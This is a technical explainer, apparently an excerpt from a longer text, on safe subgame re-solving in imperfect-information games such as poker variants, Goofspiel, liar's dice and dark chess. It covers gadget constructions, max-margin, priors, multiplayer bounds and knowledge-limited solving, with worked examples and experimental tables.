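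Σ_I max(c_I, v*_i(I)) ≤ ε + Σ_I c_I

Subtracting Σ_I c_I from both sides shows that the new values exceed the limits c_I by at most ε in total. Since the values v̄_i(I) are higher than these limits, the new values exceed v̄_i(I) by no more than ε in total either. The opponent therefore can't gain more than ε by steering towards the information sets where the values have risen.

Lower limits can even help a program move away from a bad blueprint. If player two's blueprint is to always play rock, player one's values are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors, and no other strategy for player two stays within these limits. Suppose we lower the limit for paper from 1 to 0, so that ε = 1. No strategy now satisfies all three limits, and the gadget game minimises the total excess. "Always rock" exceeds the limit for paper by 1, and the even mixture exceeds the limit for scissors by 1, so the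 two are equally good solutions. So is any other mixture that plays rock at least as often as scissors and scissors at least as often as paper. None of these strategies is more exploitable than the blueprint, although the theorem would have allowed an increase of 1.

How well this works depends on the blueprint. Burch observes that strategies from abstract games tend to have self-play values close to the equilibrium values, even when a best response could win far more against them. Brown and Sandholm give an example from a shortened version of no-limit hold'em, in which the second player wins about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand at equilibrium. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game gave an estimate of 35, although a best-responding opponent could win 112 against its strategy for the first player and 21 against its strategy for the second.

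They therefore recommend estimating what the opponent would get against the best strategy that re-solving could produce. If the estimates were exact, re-solving would give a result at least as good as that strategy. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the exploitability of max-margin's result is within 2Δ of that strategy's, provided the game has no private actions. This guarantee depends on the estimates, so the result may be worse than the blueprint.

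Treating an estimate as a strict limit can lead to odd choices. Suppose the limits are 1 and 10. One strategy gives the opponent 0.99 and 9.99, and another gives 1.01 and 0. The first satisfies both limits, but the second is probably better if the estimates could be off by more than 0.01. Brown and Sandholm deal with this by randomizing the payoff for stopping. The opponent sees the number drawn and the re-solver does not, so a value slightly above the estimate does the re-solver little harm, and lowering a value further below the estimate still brings some benefit.

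They tested all these methods on shortened versions of no-limit hold'em. The blueprints came from abstractions that group similar hands into buckets. With the finest abstraction tried in each game, exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand was:

| Method | Small flop hold'em | Large flop hold'em | Turn hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.13 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 0.55 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
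| Re-solving gadget | 5.41 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.34 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with slack, divided safely | 4.15 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Max-margin with slack, not divided | 2.59 | 16.4 | 175.5 |
| Re-solving gadget with estimated limits | 2.42 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimated limits, random payoffs and slack, divided safely | 2.26 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The safe version of reach subgame solving reduced exploitability by less than 5% compared with max-margin. In flop hold'em, a subgame begins after each of the 1,755 possible deals of three public cards, so dividing the slack equally gives each subgame only a small share, which it may not need. Letting every subgame use the full slack gives up part of the guarantee but usually worked better. Estimated limits reduced exploitability by much more, except in large flop hold'em, where they beat max-margin only with the random payoffs. Unsafe re-solving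 had the best result in one game but made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable in another.

Brown and Sandholm also re-solved subgames in response to bets that the blueprint's abstraction left out. The usual approach, treating such a bet as the nearest one in the abstraction, left a strategy exploitable for 1,465 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand. Re-solving reduced this to 150 with the re-solving gadget and 119 with reach subgame solving. Their program Libratus used these techniques in January 2017 to beat four leading professionals by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands.

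### Mixing in the opponent's range

Burch's other improvement gives the re-solver a reason to keep lowering root values even where the opponent would stop. It adds a hidden coin flip at the start of the gadget game. With probability p, the opponent must enter the subgame with a fixed estimate of their range. With probability 1 − p, they choose between stopping and continuing as usual. At p = 0 this is the ordinary gadget game, and at p = 1 it is unsafe re-solving.

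In Leduc hold'em, every value of p tested from 0.01 to 0.9 gave lower exploitability than both extremes, with either best-response or self-play limits. With best-response limits, even p = 0.01 substantially improved results against the original strategy. With self-play limits, the coin flip made results against the original strategy worse until p reached 0.8.

Burch explains informally that the opponent still controls the remaining 1 − p. As long as that share is enough to produce a range that punishes a bad strategy, the re-solver has to guard against that range. The fixed part gives the re-solver a reason to play well everywhere else.

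### Forcing the opponent to make small mistakes

In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues turned a similar idea into a rule for choosing among equilibria of the gadget game. They require the opponent to take every action at the added decisions with probability at least ε · q, where ε is a tiny positive number and q is a chosen set of positive weights called the prior. In the re-solving gadget, the opponent must therefore sometimes continue where stopping would be better. The equilibria that remain as ε shrinks to zero are gadget game sequential equilibria.

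The forced mistakes break ties. At a vanishingly small ε they can't make it worthwhile to violate a limit. But among strategies that respect the limits, the re-solver now prefers the one with the smallest

Σ_I q(I) · v*_i(I)

In the Kuhn poker example, player two must occasionally continue with the king, so player one has a reason to reduce c. The limit for the jack keeps c from falling below 1/2, which is the correct frequency.

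This concept is weaker than sequential equilibrium, which puts conditions on play throughout the game. Methods for computing such refinements usually force small mistakes at every decision, which can make the arithmetic unstable. In the gadget game, only the opponent's added decisions are artificial, and every path contains just one of them, so one forced mistake per path is enough.

Kubíček and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes nothing useful. For every equilibrium of the gadget game, some gadget game sequential equilibrium gives the opponent values at least as low at every root information set. But finding that sequential equilibrium may require a particular prior.

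The forfeit game shows how much depends on the prior. With weights q_H and q_T for heads and tails, player one minimises

q_H · (f − h) + q_T · (f − t)

where f is the probability of forfeiting. Forfeiting raises both terms, so player one stops doing it whatever the weights are. If the weights are equal, every mixture of heads and tails is equally good, and exploitability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If q_H is even slightly larger, the answer is "always heads", with exploitability 0.5. The refinement removes the obvious mistake, and at least halves the blueprint's exploitability, but it doesn't find the right mixture. Max-margin does better than "always heads" in this game, with 0.25.

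Kubíček and colleagues recommend using the opponent's range in the blueprint as a prior, with any value below 0.001 raised to 0.001. Unsafe re-solving uses the same range. The refined gadget game accepts the unsafe solution if it respects every limit; otherwise, the limits take precedence. DeepStack also used the opponent's range from its earlier strategy, but only to start the first iteration, so the range's influence could fade in later iterations.

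Standard methods need only small changes. In the linear program, the prior is added to the objective as a term multiplied by ε. The solver finds a solution to this version, checks whether it is still optimal at ε = 0, and if it isn't, reduces ε and tries again. In CFR, the opponent's strategy at each added decision is a mix of the usual strategy, with weight 1 − ε, and the prior, with weight ε, and the regrets are adjusted to match. The main experiments used ε = 0.001.

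### What the refinement achieves

The experiments covered Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and a small version of liar's dice. For each game, Kubíček and colleagues took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. They re-solved every subgame at a fixed point in the game, using 5,000 iterations of CFR, and compared three settings: no prior, a uniform prior and the blueprint prior.

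Adding a prior to a solver didn't increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than 50%. The re-solving gadget benefited more than max-margin. With the blueprint prior, the re-solving gadget performed about as well as unsafe re-solving on poor blueprints and kept its guarantee on good ones. Solving the games by linear programming gave similar results. CFR needed more iterations to converge with a prior, but stopping early with a prior was no worse than using none.

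They also ran matches in larger versions of Goofspiel and liar's dice, in which programs re-solved at every decision and used a learned value function at the depth limit. In Goofspiel, unsafe re-solving did well and max-margin did badly with any prior. In liar's dice it was the other way round. The re-solving gadget with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both. These results are weaker evidence about safety, because a program's worst result against a handful of rivals is a very rough substitute for its exploitability.

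Some learning methods may produce a similar effect without being designed to. When programs store a full table of strategies, unsafe re-solving often beats the re-solving gadget on weak blueprints, but Kubicek and colleagues found the opposite with their sampled gadget game. They attribute part of the gadget's advantage to their training algorithm, which tends to keep the probability of every action above zero, including the opponent's choice to continue.

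### Is max-margin better than re-solving?

Many researchers had good reason to regard max-margin as a strict improvement on the re-solving gadget. The re-solver's equilibrium strategies in the max-margin gadget are all equilibrium strategies in the re-solving gadget too, so max-margin narrows the choice without giving up safety. It can also guarantee an improvement. In Brown and Sandholm's tests with best-response limits, max-margin beat re-solving in all nine combinations of game and abstraction. Kubíček and colleagues also often found that it beat re-solving when they used no prior.

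But developers of strong programs had mixed experiences with the re-solving and max-margin gadgets. DeepStack's developers found that re-solving worked better in early tests. Obscuro, a program for dark chess (chess in which players see only part of the board), solves both gadgets and uses a rule of thumb to choose between the answers. Brown and Sandholm found that re-solving did far better than max-margin when the limits were estimated. The usual explanation was that max-margin relied too heavily on inaccurate value estimates.

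Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin can also lose when all the values are exact. In their example, the game starts in one of three equally likely states, and the players then play matching pennies. Player two, the opponent, can't tell state 1 from state 2. Player one, the re-solver, can't tell state 2 from state 3. Player one gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, except that matching on heads gives 2 in state 1 and matching on tails gives 3 in state 2.

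Let a be player one's probability of choosing heads in state 1, and b the probability in states 2 and 3. At equilibrium, a = 1 and b = 1/4. The blueprint has the correct b but a = 0. (The paper's text swaps the two values of a, but the root values it lists fit this version.) The undivided values for player two are:

| Player one's strategy | a | b | Player two's value in states 1 and 2 | Player two's value in state 3 | Exploitability |
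|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 1/4 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 2/3 |
| Max-margin, worst solution | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Max-margin, best solution | 2/3 | 1/2 | −11/18 | −1/6 | 1/18 |
| Equilibrium | 1 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/12 | 0 |

The blueprint's mistake is in state 1, but the smallest margin is in state 3, where there is little left to gain. Max-margin therefore moves b to 1/2, which is best for state 3 alone and makes player one's result in state 2 worse. Player one should care about the total across all states, because chance picks the state in the real game, whereas the gadget lets player two start in state 3 every time.

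Forced mistakes would improve a in the max-margin gadget, since player two would sometimes start in the other information set. But b would stay at 1/2, so the exploitability would be at best 1/18. The equilibrium strategy has margins of 2/3 and 0, so the re-solving gadget permits it. The refined re-solving gadget selects it when player two's two information sets have equal weights. Equal weights are the blueprint prior here because player two has made no earlier choices.

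This example disproves the claim that max-margin is always at least as good as re-solving, but it doesn't show that re-solving is always at least as good as max-margin. Plain re-solving can return the blueprint in this example, and max-margin does better than some refined solutions in the forfeit game. The experiments support re-solving with a blueprint prior as a default, though Kubíček and colleagues haven't tested their refinement with reach subgame solving or in full-size poker.

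No prior can help when the best strategy is outside the permitted set, as it is for the "always rock" blueprint. In general, finding the best continuation requires solving the whole game with the re-solver's earlier strategy fixed. The full gadget, a larger construction, avoids this by using a learned value function for the parts of the game that branch off before the subgame. It can account for the opponent's real alternatives, but the value function is hard to train, and the gadget grows in proportion to the length of the game.

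## Where does the reasoning stop holding?

The results so far assume two players whose payoffs add up to zero, perfect recall, and a subgame small enough to write down. Some of these results still hold without these assumptions.

### More players and shared losses

The linear identity and the local test apply to one player at a time, with everyone else's strategy fixed, so they work with any number of players and any payoffs. If every player passes the local test, the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

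The safety theorem limits the opponent's payoff. This protects the re-solver only because whatever the opponent fails to win goes to the re-solver. Suppose instead that the old subgame strategy gives both players 2 and a new one gives both players 0. The new strategy stays within the limit because it lowers the opponent's root value by 2, but it also lowers the re-solver's value by 2.

With three players, the protection can fail even if the payoffs always add up to zero. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which player one chooses an old or a new action, while player two chooses to stay or leave. Player three has no choice.

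| Player one | Player two | Player one's payoff | Player two's payoff | Player three's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old action | Stay or leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New action | Stay | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| New action | Leave | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Player two originally stays. If player one switches to the new action, the most player two can get is still 0, so a limit on player two's value allows the switch. But player two now loses 1 by staying. When player two leaves to avoid that loss, player one loses 1 instead, and player three keeps the gain.

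A limit on player three's value would have prevented the switch, because that value rises from 0 to 1. But even limits on every opponent's value don't guarantee player one a payoff. Player two might have two equally good actions, one of which moves a chip from player one to player three. Morrill and colleagues point out that, outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy has no guarantee against arbitrary opponents. A player can still look for the strategy with the best worst case, but this means assuming that all the others collude, which can be far too pessimistic.

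Li and Huang use a different measure of safety, the best-response gap, which is the most that any single player can gain by changing strategy. They prove that re-solving a subgame for one player changes the gap by a limited amount:

Gap(new) ≤ Gap(old) + A + Θ + Σ_q M_q + ε

- A is the most the re-solver could have gained inside the subgame against the others' old strategies.
- Θ limits how much the players' total payoff can change. It is zero in any constant-sum game, including poker without a house fee.
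- M_q adds up the amounts by which opponent q's best-response values at the root exceed what q was getting under the old profile.
- ε is the part of A that the new strategy fails to collect.

In the three-player example, M is 1 for player three and every other term is 0. The gap rises from 0 to 1, exactly as much as the bound allows.

The term A may look odd, since it penalises the re-solver for fixing a mistake. Li and Huang explain it with a two-player zero-sum game. The opponent could end the game at once and get 1, but enters a subgame where the re-solver mistakenly accepts 0 instead of winning 1. When the re-solver fixes this, the opponent's payoff from entering falls from 0 to −1, so the gap between ending the game and entering the subgame grows from 1 to 2. The re-solver's strategy is no more exploitable than before, because a best-responding opponent gets 1 either way, so a larger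 gap is not always worse for the re-solver.

The standard gadget game also needs new weights when there is more than one opponent. It weights root states using only chance and the re-solver's range, but the weights for one opponent should also include the other opponents' choices. Without them, a limit can appear to be broken even if the strategy hasn't changed.

In three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, re-solving with the standard gadget raised the gap beyond a small tolerance in 29% of cases in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc. Li and Huang's program calculates the bound after each re-solve and keeps the blueprint if the bound is too high. This check rejected every harmful change. In Leduc it accepted 86% of the gadget's changes, so about 12% were harmless but still rejected. The check took 27 seconds in a six-player game where re-solving took 170 minutes. Pluribus, a six-player poker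 program, re-solves without such a guarantee and still plays at a superhuman level.

### Following a mediator's recommendations

Outside two-player zero-sum games, CFR still keeps each player's regret small, but the players' average strategies may not approach a Nash equilibrium. Averaging each player's strategy separately loses the correlation between the players' choices across iterations.

Economists describe correlated play by imagining a mediator who draws a plan for every player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, then privately tells each player what to do. Giving equal probability to every round in a record of many CFR rounds produces one such distribution.

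Let s be the plans that the mediator draws, and μ(s) their probability. If player i takes action a at information set I instead of obeying, the average gain in counterfactual value is

Σ_s μ(s) · [v_i(I,a | s) − v_i(I | s)]

Here v_i(I | s) is the counterfactual value of I when the other players follow s throughout and player i follows s from I onwards. If the record comes from CFR, this average is the regret the algorithm stores.

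Morrill and colleagues describe the change of plan that this quantity measures as a counterfactual deviation, and compare it with two older types:

| Type of deviation | Before the chosen decision | At the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Ignores recommendations in order to get there | Takes a new action | Obeys |
| Causal | Obeys | Takes a new action | Ignores recommendations |
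| Action | Obeys | Takes a new action | Obeys |

Each type has a blind version and an informed one, in which the player sees the recommendation at the chosen decision before deciding whether to follow it.

A player who deviates from one recommendation can gain by obeying later ones. In one of their examples, player one privately chooses normal or better seats for both players, at no extra cost, and then each player chooses event X or Y. They get nothing if they choose different events. If they choose the same event, player one gets 1 at X or 2 at Y, plus 1 for better seats. The mediator always recommends normal seats, then sends both players to X or Y with equal probability. Obeying earns player one 1.5 on average. Choosing better seats and then obeying earns 2.5, and the counterfactual values show this gain. A causal deviation doesn't help, because player one then ignores the second recommendation,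 meets the other player only half the time, and earns at most 1.5 on average.

But a player can pass every counterfactual test and still have a reason to disobey. In a version of matching pennies, player one first decides privately whether to aim for a match or a mismatch. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player one wins 1 if the aim succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The mediator chooses between two sets of recommendations with equal probability:

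| Player one's aim | Player one's coin | Player two's coin | Player one's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| Match | Heads | Tails | −1 |

Obeying the mediator earns player one 0 on average. At the information set where player one has aimed for a match, heads and tails both have a counterfactual value of 0, because player two plays heads half the time and tails half the time. But whenever the mediator *recommends* a match, player two plays tails. If player one obeys the first recommendation and then always chooses tails, they win every time.

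Counterfactual values miss this because they leave out π_i. They count every draw as if player one had aimed for a match, including draws in which the mediator recommended a mismatch. Averaging over all these draws loses the information that the first recommendation gives about player two. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, so a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the others and leaving out π_i is harmless.

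The same problem affects CFR in practice. Morrill and colleagues ran it on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. After choosing a move, player one also predicts whether player two will play rock, and earns a bonus of b for correctly predicting that they will or b/3 for correctly predicting that they won't. In this kind of game, learning players tend to cycle through the six pairs of different moves. Player two then plays rock a third of the time overall, so predicting rock earns b/3 on average and predicting another move earns 2b/9. CFR therefore favours predicting rock after every move by player one. But when player one plays rock, player two never does. If the cycle were exact, player one would miss a bonus of b/3 in a third of the rounds. In the experiments, the possible gain from causal and action deviations stopped shrinking, as we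 would expect from this argument.

One remedy is to multiply the values in each draw by the probability that player i's own plan leads to I. In the matching game, only draws that recommend a match then count, and switching from heads to tails gains 1/2 · [1 − (−1)] = 1. Morrill and colleagues prove that a version of CFR with these weights rules out action deviations. But the weights are zero at decisions that the player's own plan avoids, so this version can't find the double change needed in In or Out.

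Counterfactual deviations also follow a single path, so they miss the correction needed in MacQueen's game, where player one has to change two separate decisions. Checking from every information set fixes this, as explained earlier.

*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, by Morrill and colleagues, covers all these types with one algorithm. At each decision, a deviating player can look at the recommendation before acting, follow it without looking, or choose a new action without looking. Allowing every combination usually takes too much computation, because the number of things the player might remember grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The paper identifies four smaller sets of deviations that a program can handle efficiently. Stronger sets usually led to better results in its test games.

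### Re-solving a mediator's plan

A mediator may also want to improve part of a plan during play. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) shows how to do this for two players in games without chance events. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by disobeying the mediator, who gives each recommendation only when the player reaches that decision and gives no more to a player who disobeys.

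The mediator's plan needs a probability for many pairs of action sequences, one sequence from each player, so it can be much larger than two separate strategies. For Battleship on a 3 × 2 grid, it has more than 100 million entries. Re-solving lets the mediator compute only the part that play reaches.

In a zero-sum game, re-solving for one player needs only upper limits on the other player's root values. Here the mediator has to look after both players' incentives, and lowering a player's value can be harmful if that player was obeying. Ling and Fang use three groups of constraints:

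1. For recommendations inside the subgame, obeying must be worth enough compared with the best way to disobey.
2. For players who have obeyed so far, the subgame must be worth at least a certain amount. Otherwise they might have had a reason to disobey earlier.
3. For players who disobeyed before the subgame, it must be worth no more than a certain amount.

The third group needs separate limits for different disobeyed recommendations, even at the same root information set. A player can infer something from the recommendation about what the mediator told the other player, and this affects the deviator's chances in the subgame. These counterfactual values replace π_-i with the joint probability of the player's recommendation and the other player's actions.

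If obeying a recommendation is worth more than disobeying it under the blueprint, the mediator has some slack. Suppose obeying is worth 5 and disobeying is worth 3. Ling and Fang split the difference equally, so the value of obeying may fall to 4 and the value of disobeying may rise to 4. If two root information sets can come after the recommendation, they share the allowed fall of 1 equally, so the value of obeying may fall by 0.5 at each.

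The allowance has to cover every subgame, even though the players will enter at most one. When a player decides at the start whether to obey, they don't know which subgame they will enter, but they know the mediator will re-solve it.

Ling and Fang tested the method on Battleship games in which the first hit sinks a ship and ends the game. A player gets 1 for sinking the other's ship and −2 for losing their own, so their combined payoff is highest when both ships survive. In the largest test game, with six squares, the blueprint had both players act at random, which was already an equilibrium. Re-solving cut the players' combined loss in each of the 36 subgames from 0.0123 to 0.0077. Across all 36, this lowered the chance of a ship sinking after the opening shots from about 44% to 28%, without giving either player a reason to disobey. No improvement was possible in the smallest test game.

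### When a player forgets

The derivation relies on perfect recall when we take π_i(h) outside the sum over the states in an information set. If a player forgets an earlier choice, states with different values of π_i can be in the same information set, and then there is no common factor to take out.

A small single-player game shows the damage. The player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses left or right again:

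| First choice | Payoff if the second choice is left | Payoff if the second choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 |
| Right | 0 | 2 |
| Counterfactual value of the second choice | 1 + 0 = 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 |

Suppose the player plans to choose left both times. Changing only the first choice lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. At the second decision, left has the higher counterfactual value. Both local gains are therefore zero, but choosing right both times would earn 2.

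The counterfactual value gives both states at the second decision a weight of 1, as if the player could reach both with certainty, but the player's probabilities of reaching them must add up to 1. The backward proof also fails, because it relies on the player choosing the best continuation separately after each first choice, and here the same second decision follows both.

With imperfect recall, CFR still keeps regret small at each information set, but the sum of these regrets may no longer bound the player's total regret (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012, *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*).

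Programmers often want players to forget, because merging information sets saves memory. Lanctot and colleagues looked for cases where this is safe. In their die-roll poker, each player rolls a private die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, a player can forget the separate rolls and remember only their sum. A 1 followed by a 5 leaves the player in the same position as a 4 followed by a 2.

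Lanctot and colleagues call a game well-formed if, for all the merged information sets, the payoffs and chance probabilities that follow are proportional, the opponent can't tell the merged cases apart, and the player can't tell them apart later either. The regrets in the separate information sets are then proportional to each other, so keeping the regret small in the merged set keeps it small in all of them. The left-right game isn't well-formed, because payoffs of 1 and −2 after one choice aren't proportional to 0 and 2 after the other. Lanctot and colleagues also give a weaker bound for games where the payoffs match only approximately.

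### When the root is too large to list

Even with two players, zero-sum payoffs and perfect recall, re-solving may be impractical because the root of the subgame can be too large. A subgame must include every state that either player can't distinguish from a state already in it, and each added state can require adding others, over many steps. In two-player Texas hold'em, the root has at most about 1.6 million states. In dark chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, a single information set can hold 10 million positions. Adding the positions that the opponent might consider possible can bring the total to 10¹⁴, and the full root can be even larger.

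Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, propose leaving most of it out. The simplest version of their knowledge-limited subgame solving starts from the re-solver's current information set and treats three kinds of state differently:

- The program re-solves play from the states that the re-solver considers possible.
- Some other states are ones that the re-solver knows are false, but that the opponent might still believe. The re-solver's strategy there stays fixed. Those states still affect the opponent's choices, so the program adds their payoffs to the opponent's options and then deletes them.
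- The program drops all more distant states.

This can make a strategy much worse. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and shows it only to the re-solver. The players then play matching pennies for a stake of 1, and the opponent wins if the coins match. Under the blueprint, the re-solver plays heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so an opponent who always plays heads wins 0.04 on average.

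If the re-solver sees the number 17, for example, it keeps the strategy for the other 99 numbers fixed at 52% heads. To balance this as far as possible, it always chooses tails for 17, which lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48%. But it makes the same correction whichever number comes up, so it always plays tails and the opponent can win 1 every time. The re-solver applies the full correction at every information set, much as two subgames can both use the same slack.

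In one of Zhang and Sandholm's three ways to recover some form of safety, the program stores each new strategy in the blueprint permanently and uses it only in later games. The stored blueprints then never become more exploitable. In the example, the first three corrections reduce the overall frequency of heads to 50.44%. In the fourth, the program needs to choose heads 8% of the time to reach exactly 50%, and the corrections stop there. The program waits until later games because if it used each solution immediately, it would again play tails for whichever number came up.

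Another option is to decide in advance where the program may re-solve and have it play the blueprint everywhere else. Re-solving is safe if the opponent can always tell the chosen information sets apart and the selection also includes any earlier information sets that lead to them. In the example, the opponent can't tell any of the numbers apart, so the program may re-solve for only one of them. If it picks that number at random before the game, it will re-solve only 1% of the time.

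The third result needs no change to the method but requires the blueprint to be an exact equilibrium strategy. Re-solving everywhere then gives an affine equilibrium strategy, which is a weighted sum of equilibrium strategies whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. No equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit it, so an opponent can exploit it only by using a strategy that is itself exploitable. This guarantee doesn't extend well to approximate equilibria, as the coin example shows, where the blueprint was only slightly wrong.

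In practice, overcorrection seems to be rare. Zhang and Sandholm built blueprints with systematic mistakes, which should make overcorrection more likely, and re-solved at every information set. Exploitability still fell in every ordinary game they tested. It went from 0.0124 to 0.0015 in Kuhn poker, from 0.181 to 0.125 in liar's dice and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc hold'em. It rose only in a version of matching pennies with 100 hidden numbers, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Their dark-chess program played well but lost 9–1 to the top-rated human player.

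### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe its successor, Obscuro, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. They calculate that the full root in dark chess can contain at least 10¹⁸ positions. Even after each player has moved twice, some pairs of positions belong to the same root only through a chain of nine links, each joining two positions that one player can't tell apart.

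Obscuro keeps the states that the opponent might believe possible and optimises its own strategy in them. The 2021 method kept that strategy fixed and removed the states. Keeping them lets Obscuro plan longer bluffs, because a bluff works only if the program would sometimes have made the same move from another position. Obscuro still drops the more distant states.

This method has no safety guarantee. Obscuro doesn't have a blueprint for the whole game either, so it takes its limits from the values the opponent got in its search on the previous move. It uses these instead of best-response values, which were unreliable deep in the tree. If the new strategy satisfies all the limits, Obscuro uses max-margin; otherwise, it uses the re-solving gadget. When it has too few possible positions, it also adds a random sample of them and assumes the opponent knows the true position in each.

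Zhang and Sandholm prove that, given unlimited time, the way Obscuro builds and solves its search tree produces average strategies that approach an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum game. The program alternates between improving both players' strategies with a variant of CFR and adding positions to the tree that at least one player's current strategy could reach. A position that neither player tries to reach can't give either of them a reason to deviate, so the program can leave it out.

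That theorem doesn't cover Obscuro's play in a real match. The program has only a few seconds per move, and it uses Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, to evaluate positions as if nothing were hidden. It also plays its latest strategy instead of the average one, and randomizes among at most three moves.

Liu and colleagues introduced a safe version of knowledge-limited solving in 2023. It requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every strategy the opponent could use. Zhang and Sandholm decided against it because this requirement keeps the new strategy close to the blueprint, which is a serious drawback when the blueprint comes from a shallow search. The requirement would also have prevented the longer bluffs.

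The match results were strong:

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-rated human player | 20 | 80% |
| Obscuro with its strategy fixed outside the current information set | 1,000 | 58.0% |

Obscuro ran on an ordinary desktop computer in the games against humans. The last row suggests that optimising the extra states helps, but restricting how much the program randomises made a bigger difference, and the program scored 70.2% against a version without that restriction. None of these scores limits how exploitable the program could be. However, the top-rated player lost the match 16–4 even though he had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten.
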